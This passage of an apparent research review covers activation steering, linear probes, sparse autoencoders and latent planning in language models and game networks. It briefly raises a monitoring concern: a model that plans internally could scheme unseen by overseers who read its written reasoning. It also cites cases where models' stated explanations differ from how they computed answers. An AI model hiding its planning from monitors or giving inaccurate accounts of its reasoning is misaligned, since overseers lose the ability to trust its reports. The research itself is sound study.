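The cheese vector was the difference between two sets of activations in the maze network. Turner showed that it could be used with a similar vector for the top right corner, making the mouse ignore the cheese and drawing it to the corner. The team conjectured that such simple changes could alter many safety-relevant properties of a network without retraining it.

In May 2023 Turner and colleagues announced that the same kind of subtraction worked on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, over 400 times as many as the maze network. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) calls the method activation addition. Researchers run the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations just before a chosen layer. They then subtract one set of activations from the other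 and add a multiple of the difference while the model processes another prompt.

The unaltered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked this example from 30 attempts, so it is weak evidence of how well the method usually works.

When the team added a steering vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% normally. Vectors for other topics mostly made the model discuss the topic only 5% to 20% more often. On OPT, a language model from Meta, a steering vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but also made the text less fluent. In the early experiments, the team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French and didn't find one.

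These methods came only partly from the maze research. As Turner and colleagues explain, researchers were doing arithmetic on word vectors in 2013, and by 2016 others were adding a "smile vector" to image generators to make faces smile. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues steered a language model by adding vectors to its activations, but they had to find each vector by gradient descent, a slow, iterative process. The maze team avoided this search by computing the vector directly, subtracting one set of activations from another. Turner and colleagues also cite the maze study as a reason to expect the middle layers to work best, although their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48.

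In 2023, Kenneth Li, who had led the original OthelloGPT study, and three of his coauthors on that study independently developed a method for language models similar to that of Turner's team. They trained probes to find attention heads whose activations differ between true and false statements, then intervened at those heads to steer the model toward truthful answers. The only link with games is that the same people did both projects. Turner's team, by contrast, described the maze experiments as an earlier use of their technique.

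### How reliable steering is

A vector from one pair of prompts also picks up accidental differences between them. In 2024 Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead. Hubinger and Turner were both among the authors. To steer a model toward or away from flattery, for example, each pair could consist of the same question with a flattering answer and with an honest one. With $N$ pairs, the vector is

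$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two answers.

This became the standard method. It works on average for many behaviours, but *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), citing a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, reports that it pushes behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. The 2026 paper proposes a correction based on how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. The corrected vectors did better than standard ones in all 25 conditions tested, so some of the unreliability may be fixable.

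Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering can be unreliable, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences $h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$ pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The earlier maze study had found a similar limit, as a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place.

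Braun also used seven types of prompt to make steering vectors for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A successful steering vector is therefore not necessarily the direction the model itself uses for a behaviour, which matters when researchers use steering to test a theory about a network's internals.

Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the target. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters up and down on seven behaviours, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each one, Raj looked for the strongest useful setting that lowered accuracy on three standard benchmarks by no more than a fixed amount, then tested that setting on new questions.

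With an allowance of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable setting. Of the other 24, 9 still changed the behaviour and stayed within the allowance on the new questions. With an allowance of three points, 40 of 55 did. Raj's strict statistical test may account for some of the failures under the one-point allowance. But even the settings chosen under the three-point allowance reduced accuracy on a separate set of arithmetic problems by 10 points on average. That set had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations.

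Raj chose these settings using multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote free text instead, a language model scored their answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Making things up | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only flattery could be steered as intended in both directions. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, much as the cheese vector worked only when subtracted. Steering in either direction made the models make up slightly more information. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the shift was specific to these vectors.

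In 2023 Turner and colleagues hoped that steering would be more reliable and effective than prompting. Their early evidence came from a weak comparison, in which the "prompt" was just the word "weddings" placed before the text, which they admitted no prompt engineer would do. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a much fairer comparison of 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, including ordinary prompts that a language model wrote for each concept. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than these prompts without causing more side effects.

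The method closest to the cheese vector, a plain difference of averages, did poorly. On the smaller model, it raised the score for expressing the concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and reduced fluency by 0.26, while the prompts raised the concept score by 0.96 and reduced fluency by 0.01. A newer method that learns how strongly to steer at each word raised the concept score by 1.31 but made the answers drift much further from what the user had asked. Users can adjust the strength of steering continuously, though, and Yang and colleagues think this keeps it useful when someone wants a very strong effect.

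All these reliability tests used models with at most 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Larger models might respond more predictably to steering, or less.

### Directions for places and truth

Steering by addition makes sense only if networks represent some concepts as directions in activation space. This idea, the linear representation hypothesis, also came from the word vectors of 2013. The Othello network seemed to be a counterexample until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours", which showed that it supported the hypothesis.

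Linear representations are also convenient for research because a transformer's activations are a running sum of its components' outputs, so researchers can split a linear reading into what each component contributed. Nanda and colleagues used this to trace how OthelloGPT identifies empty squares, which a nonlinear probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have already used, and they write this in a direction almost opposite to "empty". The average similarity between the two directions was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

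One small network is weak evidence for a claim about all networks, and Barez and colleagues still list linear representation as a hypothesis. Braun's results suggest that the hypothesis holds much better for some behaviours than for others.

Researchers have used linear probes to argue that language models represent facts about the world, as OthelloGPT represents the board. These claims are harder to check because the answer can often be inferred from the text alone. For instance, a place name that ends in "-shire" is probably English. Garg therefore compared the probes with a simple predictor that used only the text, as in the Othello work.

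Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama 2 represents the coordinates of places. Using only short runs of letters from the names, Garg could explain 61% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The published probes closed 63% to 77% of the remaining gap. This is good evidence that the model has information about where places are that goes beyond their spelling. (Their study also probed for dates, which Garg includes in the comparison, but Garg's conclusions are about places.)

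There is no such evidence at the scale of a single city. For locations in New York City, spelling alone explained 33% of the variation, give or take about four points, while the probes explained 22% on the smaller Llama model and 36% on the largest. The probes may have been detecting little more than borough names and the numbers in addresses, so they can't show that the model has a map of the city.

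Probes for truth did well in the most demanding test. Marks and Tegmark had reported in 2023 that language models represent true and false statements along a linear direction. Garg could predict whether statements comparing two numbers were true from their wording alone, with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's success on them is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But when Garg trained this wording-based predictor on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it did no better than guessing. The published probes were 97% accurate in the same test, so they read something common to both kinds of statement that wording can't explain.

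A fourth set of probes predicts a user's age, gender, education and social status from a model's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but predictions from the words of the conversation alone were 92% to 98% accurate. The researchers used role-played conversations written to reveal these attributes, so the test can't show whether the model forms an internal representation of the user.

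Garg's method doesn't test whether a language model uses any of this information. In Othello, researchers edited one disc in the network's activations and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the new board. If someone edits a language model's activations to place Paris a hundred kilometres further north, the correct output is much harder to specify exactly.

### Board games as a test for sparse autoencoders

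Probes find only what researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which the maze researchers also used, avoid this problem. Barez and colleagues note that by the middle of 2024 researchers could use them to extract features from language models with billions of parameters. But it is hard to tell whether one autoencoder has done a better job than another, because nobody has a list of the features such a model contains.

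In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues used board games to evaluate autoencoders. Because a program can compute the state of every square in every position, researchers can check whether a feature is active exactly when, for example, the disc on D5 belongs to the opponent. They can then count how many such facts an autoencoder has captured. For a language model, they would have to judge from examples what each feature seems to mean.

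How well a board game tests autoencoders depends on which facts about the board researchers score them against. If researchers had scored autoencoders on OthelloGPT by whether the features matched black and white discs, one that had correctly found the model's own categories, "mine" and "yours", would have looked like a failure. Language models also contain far more kinds of information than a board does. A ranking from Othello is useful for language models only if the autoencoders that do best on the game also do best on text, and scores on the game can't establish that.

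Results from language models give some reason for caution about autoencoders. Barez and colleagues discuss features that never become active, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Yang and colleagues also tried steering with autoencoder features. On the smaller Gemma model, neither of their two versions improved the overall score by even 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the concepts came from a list of labels for such features. But steering is only one use of autoencoders, and this test didn't compare autoencoders that had ranked differently on a board game.

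### From Othello to understanding

The best-known conclusion from the Othello work is about language models in general. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, wrote in the newsletter *The Batch* that the work supports the view that "LLMs build world models". He connected this to understanding, with qualifications, and acknowledged that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding. Kenneth Li, who had explained the Othello result with a story about a crow, was more careful and explicitly declined to infer understanding or intelligence from the result.

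In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) examines how far Ng's conclusion is justified. Wu accepts that OthelloGPT represents the board and uses this representation to predict moves, and asks what else follows.

The answer rests on a thought experiment in which two systems have the same map of six locations and the same procedure for finding routes. They give identical answers to every possible question about the map. Both then receive complete reports about a different set of connections between the locations. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference, because using a map and making one are separate abilities.

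The editing experiments show that OthelloGPT can use an internal representation of the board to predict moves. They don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, choose which moves to try in order to learn those rules, or remember what it had learned. The training process created the board representation from lists of moves, but training stops before anyone uses the network. In Wu's view, Ng's claim is justified if "world model" means only the representation that researchers found and its role in prediction. Ng didn't claim that the trained network could discover new games, but readers may assume something like it when they hear that a model "understands the world".

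Some language models may well have this further ability, but the evidence has to come from other tests. Wu's example is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new case. A system that solves them has inferred a rule nobody told it. Even then, the ability may belong to the whole system and not to the language model alone, because the system can include a separate program that generates and checks many candidate rules.

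Wu's analysis is mainly about what a network can do with a world model, but Ng's argument also depends on findings about one network holding for another. OthelloGPT learned from random legal moves, which cover the rules of one small, closed world very evenly. The version trained on championship games did badly on the tests by Vafa and colleagues. Ordinary text seems more like championship games, since people write for particular purposes rather than sampling every possible sentence evenly. The Othello work does establish that learning to predict a sequence can produce a usable model of whatever generates it. Whether a particular language model has a model of geography, or of the person using it, is a separate question in each case, and Garg's results suggest that the answers will differ.

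## Whether language models plan internally in the same way

Language models often plan in text that anyone can read. Before answering, a model may write out its reasoning, listing steps, trying one and dropping it for another. Latent planning happens in the activations and is not written out. This was the only kind of planning available to the game networks, which output just moves. A language model could do both at once, and its written plan might differ from the one that produces its answer.

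Language models can now carry out long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks each agent's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent has an estimated 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly improving in abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. But agents write a great deal while they work, so a long time horizon doesn't show how much planning happens inside the model.

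Whether language models plan internally matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting anyone monitoring its text.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

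A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so it could improvise a rhyming poem by writing any sensible line and looking for a rhyme only near the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) expected to find this. To check, they built an approximate copy of the model, replacing some of its components with 30 million features, many with a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced the word "rabbit".

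The trace led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features at the end of the first line represented the sound that the next line had to match. At the line break, these features activated others for two words that fit, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to end the second line with that word.

Since the copy is only approximate, Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also added a "green" feature from another poem at the line break, and the model ended its line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with anything in the first line. The same edit at other tokens had no effect.

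The rewritten line differs from the original well before its last word. It drops "like" because hunger can be called a habit directly, whereas the rabbit was a comparison. When the team traced "like" in the original line, they found that the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons. The model was using the word it would end on to choose earlier words in the line. This is the same kind of evidence as in the chess experiments, where changing what the network stores about a later move changes its current move.

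In a random sample of 25 poems, 70% of the model's lines ended with the word the researchers had added. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, adding "rabbit" produced a line about the path of a lone white rabbit. In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their features may not include the right words. They also say that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The rabbit example therefore shows that a language model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model's weights are not public.

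### "An" before "accountant"

Other researchers had claimed to find planning in language models because a probe could predict later words from the activations. Hanna and Ameisen reject this as evidence. A model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, and it has nothing to plan. They set two conditions for latent planning, both about causes:

- **Forward planning:** the model has a representation of some word or concept, and this representation causes it to output that word at least two tokens later.
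- **Backward planning:** the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If it needs this representation to write "Austin" two tokens later, it meets the first condition. But the next word would be "is" for any capital, so the representation has probably not affected the words before "Austin".

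Hanna and Ameisen therefore looked for sentences in which the next word depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. They gave such sentences to Qwen-3 models, whose weights are public, and traced the circuits of five with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common article. The middle two did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it should, in more than 80% of cases. The smaller models sometimes made errors even after computing the later word. In a similar test with "is" and "are", some computed the right number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

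In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. They activated features that promote "an", which made the model write it. When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero, "an" became less likely. In sentences where a model had wrongly chosen "a", they multiplied its planning features by five, and the right article became much more likely. Multiplying random features didn't help. Multiplying the planning features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

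None of this had much effect on sentences where "a" was correct. The model seems to write "a" by default and to depend on the plan only when "a" would be wrong.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that the model isn't just writing "an accountant" as a single chunk, like a long word. They found planning features in the "is" and "are" sentences too, and "is 1" is not a stock phrase. They also checked whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, which would make the backward step trivial. When they froze all other features, the edits had much weaker effects, so the influence mostly goes through an intermediate step.

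When writing couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model mostly improvised its rhymes. It produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time but showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending directed its attention back to the first line, from which it retrieved the sound it needed to match.

To test for planning anyway, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The largest models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features meet the first condition. To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from each line written under this intervention and from the line the model had originally written. They then had the model complete both lines with the intervention still in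 place. If the line written under the intervention had been leading up to the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely there than in the original line, but it was about equally likely in both. The intervention had changed words in the middle of the line without preparing for the new ending.

There were a few exceptions. The 14-billion-parameter model, for example, sometimes had an active feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word.

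Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn planning piecemeal, for some purposes and not others, depending on how common the task is and how much it affects the training score. The usual training method may also put little pressure on models to plan. The model predicts each next token of an existing text, so if it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an". Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs must continue from the wrong article, so they may be under more pressure to plan.

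### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were much more willing to credit language models with planning. In *What's the Plan?*, they tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and say that all of them plan.

They steered each model toward a new rhyme by taking the average difference in activations between first lines that end in the two sounds and adding it at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. Steering could also change the middle of the second line. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

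They also looked for backward planning without steering. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word, and had the model finish each line again without seeing the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The poem's subject could explain some of this. A first line about nightfall makes a second line about the moon likely, and a line about the moon may well end in "light" without any planning.

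The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different criteria for planning. Maar and colleagues count any effect above chance, while Hanna and Ameisen wanted the edited line to lead up to its new ending better than the original line did. The steering result is also ambiguous. An edit at the end of the first line could change a plan that the model makes there, or the model might make no plan and use the edited sound only when it needs a rhyme and looks back at that position.

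In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by testing where the information sits. They cite the work on Othello and Leela as a reason to expect something similar in language models. They paired first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "doom" and "dread", and copied activations from one line into the other, either at the last word or at the line break. When they copied from the "dread" line into the "doom" line, for example, they counted how often the model rhymed with "dread" instead of "doom". The table gives the results for the largest model in each of three families, with activations copied at every layer.

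| Model | New rhyme after copying at the last word | New rhyme after copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the Gemma model depends on what it has stored at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The others get the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout. In Gemma, copying works only at the last word until around layer 30 of 62, and only at the line break after that. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads pass between the two positions, they got 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break at the best single layer.

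Probes alone would have wrongly suggested that the largest model in every family uses the coming rhyme at the line break. They could decode the rhyme there in all of these models, but two of them don't use it at that point. The Sokoban probe for the player's movements misled researchers in the same way.

Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Gemma also treats the comma and the line break as two tokens, where the other models use one, but so do its smaller versions, and they don't store a usable rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui don't know the cause. Their copying experiments used only five pairs of lines, though a larger steering test gave the same pattern of results for all three models.

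A model that stores the rhyme at the last word might still be planning there. Copying activations can't show whether it is, because the activations at "dread" encode the word's sound whether or not the model has begun to represent words that rhyme with it.

### Language models that play board games

Some researchers have trained language models on board games, where they can check each move. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters only on written records of chess and three other games. The model can track the board, list the legal moves and estimate how likely each is to win.

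External planning uses a separate program that queries the model about one position after another and searches through the answers. The model's chess rating was 2923 without search, 2988 when the program explored 100 lines of play, and 3209 when it explored 2,000.

In internal planning, the model does the search itself by writing it out. Schultz and colleagues turned search trees into text and trained the model to produce such text before it moves. In one position, the model initially ranked a move to d6 highest. After writing out its top three moves and looking one step further along each, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its rating rose as the trees got larger.

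"Internal" here means only that the model searches without an outside program. It writes out every position and evaluation, so this is not latent planning. The work shows that a transformer can learn all the parts of a search, including the comparison of outcomes, which nobody has found inside Leela. But Schultz and colleagues taught the model the procedure step by step. They measured how well it played and did not look for a plan in its activations.

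Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the internals of language models that had learned to play tic-tac-toe. They started with three ordinary language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, rewarded each one for good moves, and let it reason freely in writing before each move. The best model found the best move 8% of the time before this training and about 76% of the time afterward.

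Even before training, probes could perfectly identify from the activations whose turn it was and how far the game had gone. They were much worse at identifying whether the player had a certain win or needed to block, scoring 0.69 before training and 0.68 after, where 0.5 is guessing. The best model also didn't treat a board and its mirror image or rotation as the same problem, choosing matching moves only about 57% of the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught it to make better use of what the prompt already states, rather than to search.

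They also ran a causal test on pairs of boards that differ in the position of one piece and have different best moves. They copied activations from one board to the other at the point where the model gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, the model then played the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. At three earlier layers, copying made no difference.

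The written reasoning suggests something quite different. In one position, the best model was playing X and could win by completing the middle row. It picked the right square, but its stated reason was a diagonal that O had already blocked. In another, it was playing O and wrote that its move would force X to block, after which O would win, but the square where X was supposed to block already had an X in it. Nagar and Tan note that the move was still optimal, but so was any legal move, because O had only two and X wins on the next turn after either.

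These few examples, chosen to illustrate a point, show that the text can be wrong when the move is right, but they don't show what produced the move. The probes don't settle this either, because they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. As Nagar and Tan acknowledge, the probes would have missed any plan the model formed while writing.

Better evidence of such a mismatch comes from arithmetic. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one. But Lindsey and colleagues found that it had estimated the answer, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, raises the same problem for language models that play chess, whose fluent explanations may have no connection with how they chose their moves.

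### Side by side with the game networks

The clearest difference from the game networks is what the plan contains. The Sokoban network stores a route, with a direction for every square along it. In the language models, researchers have found a single word or sound represented at the end of the phrase, and no representation of the words in between. "Rabbit" influences the model's choice of "like", but nobody has found "like a starving" represented in advance. In the terms used for games, this is look-ahead toward a goal, and "plan" is only a loose description of it.

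The planning horizon also looks shorter in language models. Probes could predict box moves in Sokoban 50 steps ahead. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, and in ordinary prose their probes for the eighth token ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. But tokens and moves are poor units to compare, because one push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, whereas many different lines can end in "rabbit" and a poet can repair most bad starts.

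Claude shows something like a choice between alternatives. It had "rabbit" and "habit" active together, and used "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". This resembles Leela, which looks ahead along two lines of play at once. In both cases, an evaluation of the alternatives is missing. No experiment has found a language model estimating how good the line ending in "habit" would be and comparing it with the one ending in "rabbit". The Sokoban network comes closer, since its routes compete and a route that hits a wall loses strength.

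The Sokoban network also uses one mechanism everywhere on the board, and retrained versions developed much the same one. Language models are far less uniform. Within one Qwen model, separate circuits choose "an" and find a rhyme, and for rhyme alone, Gemma and Llama use information stored in different places. Leela is somewhere in between, with a head that matters a lot for one pattern of moves and less for others. Training on one game encourages a network to get good at one kind of planning, whereas training on all sorts of text may favor many small tricks. Hanna and Ameisen think roughly this happens in language models.

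The Sokoban network solves more levels when researchers give it extra time to compute before it moves. A language model runs through its layers once for each token, so researchers can't give it extra time in the same way, but they can give it more tokens to process before it answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, reports that repeating a maths problem in the prompt substantially improves answers given without written reasoning ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The second copy contains no new information, so the gain must come from the additional processing. In Sokoban, researchers could also watch the plan improve during the extra time. Greenblatt measured only scores, and better heuristics could explain the gain just as well as planning could.

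### What small models leave open

Researchers found most of these mechanisms in models that were far from the most capable of their time. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and tested only the behaviour of a 32-billion-parameter model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model in 2024.

Larger models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and several colleagues gave models questions from 43 benchmarks and allowed no written reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. A later test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because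 the model got nearly everything right. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

GPT-6 Astra did especially well on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups, so it can carry out long hidden computations. That makes latent planning more plausible, but the test doesn't distinguish following a chain from comparing possible futures.

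Whether small models are a good guide to large ones seems to depend on the task. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the circuit for combining two facts looks similar in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and in Claude. But the way models handle rhyme differs even between consecutive sizes of Gemma 3. The 27-billion-parameter version stores a usable rhyme at the line break, while the 12-billion-parameter version doesn't.

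Checking the largest models directly is difficult. Hanna and Ameisen's method needs a set of features trained for each model, and few such sets exist for large models with public weights. Ma and Rui's method requires far fewer resources, but it still needs access to the model's activations, and only the developers of the leading commercial models have that access.

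## How the choice of games biases the conclusions

Most of the evidence about planning inside neural networks comes from five kinds of game. Researchers chose these games largely for convenience, and the features that make a game convenient may also affect what researchers find. The table compares the main network for each game.

| Network | What it learned to do | Parameters | A place for each square? | Trained to plan? | Strongest evidence |
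|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (the mouse) | Reach the cheese | 3.5 million | Yes | No | Changing one activation often sends the mouse to a chosen place |
| Othello (OthelloGPT) | Predict legal moves | About 25 million | No | No | Editing the internal board changes the predicted moves to match |
| Go (Leela Zero) | Predict search results and the winner | 47 million | Yes | Indirectly, by imitating search | One channel carries most of the effect of a distant stone on a ladder |
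| Chess (Leela) | Predict search results and the winner | 109 million | Yes | Indirectly, by imitating search | The choice of move depends on information stored where a later move will land |
| Sokoban | Solve levels in few steps | 1.29 million | Yes | Indirectly, because levels are hard without it | Researchers can trace in the weights how routes grow, back up and compete |

Training pushed the Go, chess and Sokoban networks toward foresight, although none of the networks studied was rewarded for having an internal plan. The mouse network could do well with simpler rules, and looking ahead did not help OthelloGPT with its training task.

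### What the games leave out

In all five games, the rules never change and the network has full information about the position (OthelloGPT can work out the board from the moves). The network has one task and at most a few hundred moves to choose from, and a program can check its answers. Randomly played Othello games don't provide a best move to predict, but a program can still list the legal ones.

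Suppose someone asks a language model to write a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The landlord's reaction is unknown and follows no fixed rule. The letter should get the boiler repaired without starting a quarrel, and these aims may conflict. The model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, and nobody has a list of correct choices to compare with the model's.

The Sokoban network can store in its weights the fact that a box pushed down ends up one square lower, because this is always true. A language model planning a letter to a landlord has no such simple rule for how the landlord will respond. It has to predict consequences in some other way, and studying the Sokoban network reveals little about how.

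Having only one goal may also make game networks look less like mesa-optimizers than other systems do. The Sokoban network always puts boxes on targets, so it has little use for a separate, replaceable representation of its goal. A system that gets a new goal with every request might need one. Not finding a separate objective in the Sokoban network is therefore weak evidence that such systems lack one.

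### Networks that already looked like planners

DeepMind had reported in 2019 that the Sokoban network design solves more levels when given extra time, which made it an obvious choice for researchers looking for planning. Bush and colleagues call it a generic model-free agent, which is a fair description of how it learns, but it was already known to behave like a planner. Similarly, Jenner chose a chess network so strong that he thought it had to be doing something like search.

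Finding plans in networks chosen this way gives little evidence of how often training produces planners. To measure that, researchers would have to choose a range of tasks and networks in advance, examine them all and report how many plan. Nobody working on these games seems to have done this. The comparison networks from the Sokoban studies, including the ResNet with a readable plan, come closest, but they also learned games that reward foresight.

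The choice of games matters for the argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization" that varied environments push training toward search. One network that learned to plan in a varied environment is consistent with the argument, but it can't show how strong this effect is. The choice of network doesn't weaken the narrower finding that this network builds routes and follows them, because that finding depends on experiments on the network's internals.

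### Layouts that make plans easy to read

Four of the five networks in the table have separate activations for each square of the board, so Jenner's and Bush's teams could guess where to look for a plan. OthelloGPT has no such layout, so researchers had to search its activations for a representation of the board.

A network's layout also influences the algorithm it learns. Information in the Sokoban network mostly travels one square per layer, so a route would naturally grow square by square. A network that connects distant squares directly might solve the same levels differently. Barez and colleagues suggest that this kind of local processing may produce mechanisms that are more modular, or easier to separate into parts, than those in transformers. They add that large studies of the question are scarce. Some methods developed on transformers, including steering vectors, have worked with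 varying success on newer recurrent language models, but it is unclear which findings depend on a network's design.

A language model has a position for each token of its text, but none for the end of a sentence it hasn't written yet. Even for a task as simple as rhyming, Gemma and Llama use information stored in different places. The game results are therefore still good evidence that the networks studied have plans, but poor evidence that plans are generally stored one step at a time in predictable locations.

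### A filter with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much this kind of selection can bias the conclusions. Suppose there are 1,000 networks, all of which plan. In 50 of them, each step of the plan is stored in its own place, while in the other 950 the plan is spread through the network in no obvious order.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 planning networks store their plans tidily. A research group tries simple probes on all of them and continues only with those that give a clear picture. The probes work on 48 of the tidy networks and, by luck, on 2 of the others. The group studies these 50 networks, makes no mistakes, and reports that 48 have tidy plans. Readers conclude that 96% of planning networks store their plans tidily, when the true figure is 5%.

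The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of tidy networks divided by the number of untidy ones:

$$\frac{48}{2} = \frac{50}{950} \times \frac{48/50}{2/950}$$

The first fraction on the right is the true odds, 1 to 19. The second is how much more likely a tidy network is to pass the filter, 456 times. Multiplying them gives odds of 24 to 1, or 96%. Testing more networks, even 10,000, would still give about 96%, because the filter multiplies the odds by 456 regardless of sample size.

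It would help if the group also reported the 950 networks on which its probes failed. Readers wouldn't know how many of those had tidy plans that the probes missed, so the true share could be from 4.8% to 99.8%. That range is nearly useless as an estimate, but it would help keep readers from believing the 96% without casting doubt on the 48 tidy plans the probes did find.

Nobody knows how strong the corresponding filter is in research on games, because researchers rarely report which networks they considered and dropped.

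### Keeping the puzzles that the network solves

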